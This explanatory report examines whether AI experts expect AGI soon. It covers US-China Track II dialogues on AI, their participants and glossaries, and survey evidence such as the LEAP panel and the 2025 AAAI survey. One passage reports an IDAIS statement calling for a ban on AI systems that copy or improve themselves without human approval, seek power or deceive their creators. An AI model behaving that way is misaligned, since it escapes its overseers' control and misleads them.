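# Whether AI experts expect advanced AI soon, and what Track II dialogues add to the evidence

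## What skeptics, believers and Track II dialogues are

Experts disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Some expect it within a few years, and others think it is decades away or that today's methods will never produce it. Most attempts to find out which group is larger rely on surveys, but people who attend private meetings on AI also report what they hear. One attendee commented on a 2025 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, on whether China is racing to build AGI. The attendee wrote that experience of AI Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries, "suggests there are more skeptics than believers", but called this experience "hardly dispositive".

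### Two readings of the remark

The words "skeptics" and "believers" can be read in two ways. ChinaTalk's article stages a debate between a Believer, who holds that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. A reader who uses those words in a remark directly below the article may be borrowing the characters' names, in which case the remark means that most people at the dialogues doubt that China is racing. But the words are also common shorthand for views about the technology itself, and in that sense the remark means that most people at the dialogues doubt that AGI is near.

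The reader added that skeptics are ahead "for all of the reasons suggested in the Platonic debate", which is ChinaTalk's own name for its staged argument. Those reasons mostly concern Chinese policy, money and chips, so the phrase supports the reading about China. But in the next lines of the ChinaTalk comments, the writer wonders which country will find the right spot on a "skeptic-believer continuum" because it holds fewer dogmas about "AI's future", which sounds like a range of opinion about AGI. A different reader may have written those lines, in which case they show only how someone else understood the terms. The reading about China seems slightly more likely, but not by enough to rely on it.

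Someone can doubt that China is racing to build AGI without doubting that AGI is coming soon, or the reverse. One person may expect an American company to build AGI by 2029 and also think that Beijing is mostly interested in factory automation. Another may think AGI is forty years away and that China is wasting a fortune chasing it. Counting the people who doubt that China is racing therefore doesn't measure how many doubt that AGI is coming soon.

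### The three diplomatic tracks

The reader also did not say who was in the room. Diplomats sort international talks by how official they are:

- Track I is official talks between governments.
- Track 1.5 is unofficial talks in which some serving officials take part.
- Track II is unofficial talks between private citizens, such as scholars, former officials and company staff, on matters of state.

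Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish Track II from Track 1.5 in the same way in *Topics for track IIs*. The United States and China now discuss AI at all of these levels. Their formal AI dialogue, which has an emergency channel for incidents, is Track I. Brookings held an online event about it in November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). In August, Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). R. David Edelman, who spoke to Brookings (2026), had spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security.

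People don't need to know how to build an AI system to attend any of these dialogues. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), John Ruwitch quoted four people with experience of Track II talks: a former diplomat, a retired Air Force general and two China specialists. None of them is an AI researcher, though they may know a great deal about the rivalry between the US and China. The meaning of "more skeptics than believers" therefore depends on whether the people in the room were machine learning scientists, retired ambassadors or a mixture.

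### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI above is one of many. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, lists eight that forecasters and companies use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A more demanding definition requires AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is based on AI's effect on society rather than its abilities, and requires a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Another scores a system by comparing it with a well-educated adult across ten areas, such as memory and reasoning. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

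A system can therefore meet one definition of AGI and fail another. In 2023, a research team claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

Almost anyone can sound like a believer if AGI is defined loosely enough. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had already arrived. But R&D World noted that he had in mind an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, so he was not claiming that AI matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Other people say AGI is here because of AI's test scores. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival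 have been greatly exaggerated* that such scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world.

Forecasters who use the same definition may still have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when people use it widely, and when it later changes the economy visibly. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

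*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion over whether AGI is near, or possible at all, to people using different definitions without saying so. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition. Better definitions would therefore help, but they wouldn't resolve the whole dispute.

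### Three beliefs that people run together

A believer is someone who thinks AGI is likely within years rather than decades. This wording is close to ChinaTalk's definition of the slang term "AGI-pilled". A skeptic is someone who thinks AGI is decades away, or out of reach of current methods. People in either group may welcome AI or fear it.

Whether someone expects advanced AI soon is a separate question from whether they fear it, but the two are easily confused because some of the best-known believers are also worried. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he published an essay on its risks. Public statements can add to the confusion. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction, and many prominent researchers signed it. António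 Guterres, the UN secretary-general, presented the message as the uniform view of experts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that this glossed over deep divisions among them, including on the more basic question of whether a world transformed by AGI is coming at all.

Three beliefs are better kept separate: when AGI will come, whether current methods are enough to reach it, and how dangerous it would be.

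"Current methods" here mostly means large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and improve as developers add data and computing power. Sarma and colleagues say that whether this will be enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. People who think it will be enough point out that performance has improved predictably as models have grown, over several orders of magnitude, and see no principled reason for that to stop. Those who disagree think the models lack something that growth won't supply, such as an understanding of cause and effect or a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave that a system can use to plan.

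An expert's view of which methods advanced AI requires affects when they expect it but doesn't determine the date. Someone who thinks the field needs a new idea may also think that idea is close. Sarma and colleagues describe experts who think scaling alone isn't enough, and whose expected dates range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

AI could help people attack computer networks or design biological weapons well before it meets any definition of AGI, so a person can think AGI is far off and still be alarmed about AI.

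Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is a worried skeptic of this kind. Marcus (2025) called anyone who thinks the current paradigm is close to AGI "delusional". He doesn't rule AGI out, though. In an Axios interview, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued that language models will probably never deliver the revolution their makers promised but that AGI could. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accused the leading companies of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without the public's consent. A month later, he warned that AI would cost lives and called for more regulation, as reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

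In the same essay on the boycott, Marcus admitted to not worrying much about extinction, because people are too varied, widely spread and resilient. The next day, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed end-of-the-world scenarios as fantasies that distract from real harms. An expert asked how dangerous AI is can be very worried about one kind of harm and hardly at all about another.

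A clear example of an untroubled believer is harder to find. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has called AGI the company's ultimate goal and said that achieving it would create the world's largest industry. The statement ChinaTalk quotes is cheerful, but Wu gave no date in it and didn't mention danger, so it is weak evidence about whether he expects AGI soon or worries about it.

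Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is a better example, though harder to classify. In 2024 he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. On the date alone, he is a cautious believer. Yet he professed "zero concerns" about human extinction in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He explained at an event in Seoul in October that AI develops gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over (reported in Korean by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

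But LeCun also regards large language models as a dead end, and he left Meta to build something different at a startup called AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Someone who thinks current methods can't reach AGI is a skeptic, so LeCun is a skeptic about methods even though he is a believer about the date. ChinaTalk contrasted him with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an example of how Americans disagree about AGI's arrival. A participant in a Track II dialogue could honestly count someone with LeCun's opinions as either a skeptic or a believer.

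### How to read a median forecast

Surveys avoid some of this trouble by asking for numbers, and researchers usually report the median. This is the middle answer, with half the answers earlier or lower and half later or higher. Suppose five people say when they expect AGI, and their answers are 2029, 2031, 2038, 2060 and 2120. The median is 2038, because two people gave an earlier year and two gave a later one. The mean, or average, is about 2056. If the last person changes 2120 to 2300, the mean rises by 36 years but the median stays the same.

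Researchers tend to prefer medians for questions on which a few people give extreme answers, because those answers can shift the mean a good deal. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

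Surveys often ask experts for the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. An expert who answers 2038 is giving even odds that it arrives by then, not predicting that it will arrive that year, and may think there is a fair chance that it will arrive by 2030.

If only the date counts, "more skeptics than believers" means that the median date falls on the skeptics' side of the line between the two groups. But "years rather than decades" doesn't say exactly where that line is. Of the five people above, two are clearly believers, two are clearly skeptics, and the fifth said 2038. If the line is at 2036, ten years from now, skeptics outnumber believers three to two, but if it is at 2041, believers outnumber skeptics by the same margin.

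## How Track II dialogues on AI work and who takes part

The organizers of Track II dialogues mostly want to make a war or an AI disaster less likely, and they choose topics and participants for that purpose. Those choices affect what a participant is likely to hear about AGI. The dialogues don't collect forecasts, so there are no dates from which to calculate a median.

### Where the practice came from

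In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences, which continue today. In 1960, American and Soviet citizens began a separate series, the Dartmouth Conferences, to talk about relations between their countries. Many of them were writers, scholars and public figures rather than scientists. The practice got its name in 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville and the psychiatrist William Davidson published an article that called official diplomacy track one and unofficial contact track two.

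Participants in Track II dialogues can't commit their governments to anything, which is part of the appeal. R. David Edelman, a former American official now at MIT, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that private citizens can look for possible overlap between two countries' policies while the governments keep "total deniability". Officials can then take up some of the ideas or none. Edelman added that people in government rarely have time for such long discussions. His interviewer, Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had often heard officials doubt that Track II achieves much.

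AI now has dialogues of both the older kinds, some led by scientists and others by specialists in foreign policy and defense.

### One dialogue from start to finish

The best-documented dialogue is the one on AI and national security between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Several members described it at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that it grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019. Brookings proposed a US-China dialogue, and the first round took place that October. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu (2024) name Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador, and John Allen, a retired senior American officer, as founders.

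Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said at the Brookings event that the founders were worried about an arms race. Each country was investing heavily in AI and knew little about the other's intentions. The founders began with only two countries because rules on nuclear weapons had also started between the superpowers and spread from there.

Private donors funded the dialogue. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* credits the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Forrest opened the 2025 event with a plea for AI to protect civilians in war. The dialogue's subject is also military, though Brookings stressed that speakers' views were their own.

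Each institution brings its own team, with many of the same people returning from round to round. Xiao told Brookings that the Chinese side has a pool of some 20 to 30 experts, not all of whom attend each time. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, leads the Americans. According to Xiao and Zhu, the organizers settle the venue, topics, format and participants by consultation, so neither side simply turns up with whomever it likes. They hold about two rounds a year, in third countries when they meet in person, and they met online during the pandemic. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, the later figure coming from Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

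Xiao and Zhu report that the experts began with AI-enabled weapons, discussing how these weapons identify targets, whether they can comply with international law, and how to secure them and their training data. The experts then moved on to confidence-building measures, which are steps that make each side's behavior less alarming to the other. They have since also discussed advanced AI more generally, and AGI was one of several themes in a collection of essays by Xiao and colleagues that drew on earlier sessions. But someone could attend several rounds and hear far more about drones and nuclear command than about when AGI will arrive.

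Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that the Chinese don't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems, they have a reason to cut corners too, and the same is true in reverse. Reading the memos made it harder for either side to claim that the other didn't understand the technology.

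Participants in the meetings often work through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a war-gaming program at the Hoover Institution, began with simple hypotheticals to get people away from prepared scripts. The Chinese and American sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned something about the other's fears from the scenarios the other chose. Later, at in-person rounds, participants from both countries played on the same teams. In one type of game, an AI-enabled mistake during a conventional war threatens to cause an escalation nobody wants. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that players couldn't tell which country had made the mistake.

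For the first few years, the group published nothing about its work. Meserole said this privacy helped build trust, as did dinners and conversations outside the formal sessions. The early in-person meetings were especially valuable because participants already knew one another when the pandemic forced them to meet online.

Although the dialogues are private, governments can learn what is said in them. Xiao and Zhu disclose that the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so a participant who says something surprising can't assume that it will stay among scholars. A dialogue with serving officials present would normally count as Track 1.5, but Xiao and Zhu call theirs Track II, perhaps because the officials only observe.

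The public record is much less detailed. Each side has released its own project reports and glossaries, but these don't record who said what. The group discussed keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, a principle that later appeared in an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi.

### Why the two sides wrote a glossary

Early in the dialogue, participants realized that they lacked shared definitions for the terms they were using, which made it hard to know exactly what the other side meant. Xiao was somewhat encouraged that the five nuclear powers recognized under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks.

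A working group took on the job of defining shared terms. By February 2023, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two sides had reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they went through the first six, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality". They compared definitions that agencies of their two governments had already published, rather than looking for wording that everyone could tolerate.

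The result was two glossaries, though Forrest called it a "common glossary". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions and links to a parallel Chinese set. The two sets differ, for example, on the word "weapon". CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines weapons as instruments used to attack or defend, and divides them into offensive and defensive kinds. The American entry, which draws on Pentagon documents, doesn't make that division. It lists ammunition and equipment, and its definition of a weapons system includes the people and services needed to operate one.

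Xiao and Zhu report that the two sides still disagreed about how to distinguish an autonomous system from an intelligent one. The distinction could matter a great deal to a treaty that limits only one of them. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the working group in 2023, thought it was useful to learn why such definitions differ, even when nobody changed theirs. When the experts discussed "meaningful human control", for example, they found that each country's technical traditions and security culture affected what the phrase meant to them.

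The glossary has since moved beyond weapons. At the 12th round, in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings defines an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of global infrastructure or the livable environment unusable. A disaster could meet that definition and fall far short of human extinction, which is what many AI researchers mean by the term.

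The American glossary has no entry for AGI. When the subject came up at the 2025 event, Schneider defined it on the spot as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, then discussed whether it would replace human decisions to go to war. She also described AGI as a spectrum and thought governments' beliefs about their position on it mattered more. This approach is sensible for a war-gamer, but forecasters ask a different question. Even after years of work on the group's vocabulary, its members could still be using different definitions when they call AGI near or distant.

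### Two dialogues that publish more

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round took place in Beijing in October 2025. The discussions were off the record, but at the end the participants issued a text, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). It covers chips, AI, wireless networks and official talks, and includes recommendations for both governments and a list of everyone in the two delegations.

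A consensus text provides more information than the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue usually releases after a round, but it doesn't clearly show what individuals believe. The delegates agreed that returns on the huge investments in AI companies were still unclear. They also recommended norms for advanced AI "as the capabilities of AI models and platforms accelerates towards the concept of" AGI or superintelligence. Delegates could have accepted that wording without giving a date, whether they expected AGI in three years or thought it was little more than a concept.

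The delegates also had trouble with translation. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either safety or security, and it doesn't correspond neatly to "AI security", which American specialists often use for threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to the Pugwash model. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs. One of its founders, Fynn Heide, had helped write *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people organizing such meetings, based partly on research into earlier Track II events. When the group met in Beijing in 2024, it wrote in its statement that cooperation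 between scientists and governments during the Cold War had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

The Beijing meeting is a good example of the format, as described on the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. On the first day, scientists and governance experts shared research, discussed possible regulation and agreed on a statement. The statement called for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. On the second day, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai followed a similar pattern. The fifth, in London, ended with a warning that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders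 sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Signatories publicly endorse a particular view of AI's dangers. The organizers said the Beijing meeting was about how to develop AGI safely, so an AI researcher who dismisses the idea of AGI would have had little reason to attend.

### Who is in the room

Three published lists make it possible to count some of the participants. The table sorts people by their listed posts, or by their best-known career where the post is missing or uninformative. Dennis Blair, for example, who led the American digital economy delegation, is listed only as a visiting professor, but he is a retired admiral and a former US director of national intelligence.

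| Main occupation | Tsinghua team, 2024 | Digital economy delegates, 2025 | AI safety signatories, mostly 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and other technical experts | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Scholars of foreign policy, law and other nontechnical subjects | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Former officials and retired officers | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Company and trade association staff | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Organizers and others | 2 | 2 | 9 |
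| **Total** | **17** | **24** | **47** |

CISS named 17 members of the Tsinghua team. Only Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory on human-computer interaction, holds a clearly technical post. Ten of the 12 scholars work on international relations and security or are fellows of CISS. Two members are retired senior colonels. The list also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", who could be engineers, serving officials or others.

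The Americans are harder to count because the acknowledgments in the Brookings glossary don't name its experts. The five who spoke at the two Brookings events were Kahl, Hass, Edelman, Meserole and Schneider. They know a lot about defense, China and technology policy, and Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. None was introduced as a machine learning researcher.

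The digital economy delegates included many more business people, but they came from chipmaking, insurance, investment and trade associations. No one represented a company that trains leading AI models. The four technical experts worked on AI strategy, chips, computing and cybersecurity.

About half of the signatories of the International Dialogues are AI researchers or other computer scientists. Three of these worked for Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu AI, which build large models. Almost all the signatories listed on the page are from the first three meetings, so these figures may not hold for later meetings.

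A Track II participant could therefore be describing a room of AI scientists or one with hardly any. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, surveyed dialogues between China and Western countries in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It found eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues focused on AI since 2022, compared with at least 40 dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone. Participants in the AI dialogues were mostly experts in foreign policy and the military, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Only two of the eight dialogues were mainly about the risks of the most advanced systems.

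That survey is from May 2024. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) says that the number of Track II dialogues had increased but doesn't give a new count.

### The complaint about missing scientists

A month after Concordia's survey, Xu and Sun (2024) made the same complaint in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*. They feared that with too few scientists and company staff, the dialogues would focus too much on geopolitics at the expense of technical safety. They argued that scientists could explain how AI systems behave in practice and might be less inclined to turn a shared technical problem into a contest between countries. Their article links to Concordia's work, so it isn't clear that they reached this view from separate evidence. But Sun Chenghao is a member of the Tsinghua team and presumably knew from experience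 who usually attended.

Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the same team, described the mixture more favorably. He told Brookings that he was most impressed by the range of backgrounds among the players in the war games. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes US-China dialogues such as the Brookings-Tsinghua series as forums for "candid, technical discussions". Only one of the 17 named members of the Chinese team had a clearly technical post, so "technical" is probably an overstatement unless it includes the technical details of weapons and international law.

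A better defense of these delegations is that, if the purpose is to stop an AI error from starting a war, a retired colonel who knows how armies react to a false alarm may be more useful than someone who trains language models. The complaint is stronger when a dialogue turns to advanced AI itself. The digital economy delegates seem to have accepted this, since they recommended including AI companies in future dialogues, adding technical experts to government delegations, and creating a separate forum on loss of control for leading labs and safety experts.

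### What participants hold back

Bringing in more people from the labs would create a problem, because they know more that they could reveal. In a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Guest and Williams identified two dangers in Track II talks about advanced AI. The first, which they call proliferation, is that participants spread knowledge of how to build AI with dangerous uses. This can happen even when everyone is talking about safety. For instance, training a model on human feedback makes it easier to control and less likely to misbehave, but also more useful to whoever owns it. An American who explains the technique in detail may be helping a Chinese developer build a better product or weapon.

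The second danger is revealing how capable a country's AI already is when its government wants to keep that secret. A participant might do this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while describing which areas of research a company is funding. A rival could use this to find a weakness or plan around a strength. It might also act more boldly because it was less uncertain about what it faced. Guest and Williams were less sure whether such disclosures would speed up an AI race, because formal models of races produce conflicting results.

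AI companies have similar worries. Guest and Williams note that a developer might not want its employees to attend, in case they reveal what it has achieved internally. This makes it harder to learn about AGI timelines from the dialogues, because some of the best evidence for a short timeline would be an unreleased model or an unpublished result, and the people who know about it have strong reasons to keep quiet. Skeptics who rely on published research don't face the same restriction.

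Guest and Williams recommend lower-risk topics, such as comparing regulations, discussing which uses of AI both countries should rule out, and sharing lessons from testing models before release. Some technical subjects are also fairly safe, such as detecting abnormal behavior in AI systems, because the methods do little to make AI more powerful. A dialogue on these topics could accomplish a lot without anyone saying how close their own company was to AGI.

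Politics also limits these dialogues. Xiao told Brookings that dialogue becomes harder whenever there are new sanctions. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American side was still waiting for comparable documents from China. A Chinese participant who explains Beijing's position may therefore have no official text to cite.

In public, members are careful not to speak for anyone else. When a journalist asked at the 2025 event how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, nobody volunteered an answer, and Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. Earlier, before giving an opinion on AGI, Lu said that he was not representing China and that his view was "just my personal understanding".

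## The case that most experts are skeptics

The best evidence that most experts are skeptics comes from surveys rather than Track II dialogues. In spring 2026, the median member of a large expert panel expected AGI around 2050. A year earlier, in another survey, about three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The heads of some AI companies give much earlier dates, but they are few and need investors to believe in what they are building.

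### An expert panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members about once a month for at least three years. According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel aims to reach the kind of people policymakers consult about AI. They report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The second survey had 277 expert respondents.

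The institute drew up a separate list of candidates for each field. In computer science, it invited highly cited authors of different ages and people whose papers had received top ratings at leading conferences. The economists included people who had written well-known work on technology and members of an existing panel of US economists. For industry, the institute looked for contributors to the most advanced models and employees of well-funded AI companies. The policy experts came from the research staff of organizations such as RAND and Brookings. Invitees could recommend others, who had to meet one of several standards, such as having more than 1,000 academic citations.

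These methods produced a fairly distinguished group. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Each survey has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event, and others ask for a median estimate and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Experts also explain their reasoning in writing, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. They earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part and can win prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason to report what they really think. The prizes matter less for AGI, since it will be a long time before anyone can score a forecast for 2050.

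About 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. So do some 1,400 members of the public.

The experts who agreed to join differed somewhat from those invited. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a social movement that Murphy and colleagues defined broadly enough to include anyone working on AI safety, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues weighted underrepresented groups more and overrepresented groups less. They also weighted the four fields equally. These adjustments hardly changed the main results.

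In the panel's first three surveys, differences between the four fields were small and rarely statistically significant. That makes it less likely that one field is responsible for the late median, as it might be if the economists or policy staff expected slow progress because they don't build AI. But those surveys came before the panel's question about AGI, so they don't prove that the fields agree about its date.

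### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the institute's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked about AGI. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

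Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Panelists also estimated when this would happen if it did. The median expert's answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall forecast is later than it first appears. Multiplying the two answers gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds around the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

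The 25% chance by 2039 is a typical expert's estimate, not the share of experts who expect AGI by then. If the median year is 2050, about half of the experts gave that year or a later one, and all of them count as skeptics because 2050 is 24 years away. Those who said the 2040s probably do too. On this evidence, most of the panel are skeptics, even if many of them think there is a real chance of AGI in the 2030s.

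Company leaders give much earlier dates. Murphy and colleagues put the forecasts from the heads of leading labs between 2026 and 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* lists several examples. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Amodei's description is about as demanding as LEAP's, so different definitions can't explain most of a gap of more than 20 years.

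Skeptics explain this gap by pointing to financial incentives. As Fortune (2025) noted, early dates help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and the energy to run it. Company leaders may be sincere, and they can see unreleased models that most of the panel can't. But they have more to gain from a short timeline than a professor does. Not all technology executives agree with them, either. Gizmodo reported that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis.

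An earlier LEAP question, from 2025, gave a similar result. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average expert assigned 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities. The institute first presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but changed its wording after titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that the question was about which scenario panelists would choose in 2030.

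The panel's surveys have since covered other subjects. The ninth was about major risks from AI, and the tenth, in June and July 2026, was about benefits such as longer lives and economic growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports on the tenth, gives no new date for AGI, so the 2050 median reflects what experts thought before the advances of the second half of 2026.

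### The AAAI survey of 2025

Skeptics' most widely quoted number comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The association surveyed its wider community as part of a study of the field's future, which 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

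AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, and those who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger opinions about AGI than the rest.

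The statement that respondents judged was about a method and included no date. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the question as one about large language models, although the survey's phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader. The survey is good evidence that many academic researchers were skeptical of those approaches in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about when they expected AGI.

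The survey result is also old. Four months after AAAI published it, a Google AI system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Some of the 475 respondents have probably changed their minds since, though others may see such achievements as impressive but still far from AGI.

### Abilities that models lack

Those who doubt that larger models will be enough can point to gaps that the AAAI study identified, which are summarized in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Models struggled with long-term planning, couldn't keep learning after training, and had nothing like a person's memory of particular events. They were also weak at reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world.

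The argument about causes is one reason more data might not help. A model that only reads text or watches video learns which things tend to occur together. Intervening, such as by pushing a glass to see whether it falls, helps to find out what causes what. AAAI adds that writers leave out much of the common sense they assume their readers have. If that is right, a larger collection of text would have the same omissions.

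Many respondents also thought models needed a different kind of reasoning. Of those who answered the question, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

Believers reply that developers no longer rely on text alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model works on an answer, and software that lets it act as an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so it doesn't learn only from existing text. AAAI's own chapter on physical AI says that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes, and that there is no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots.

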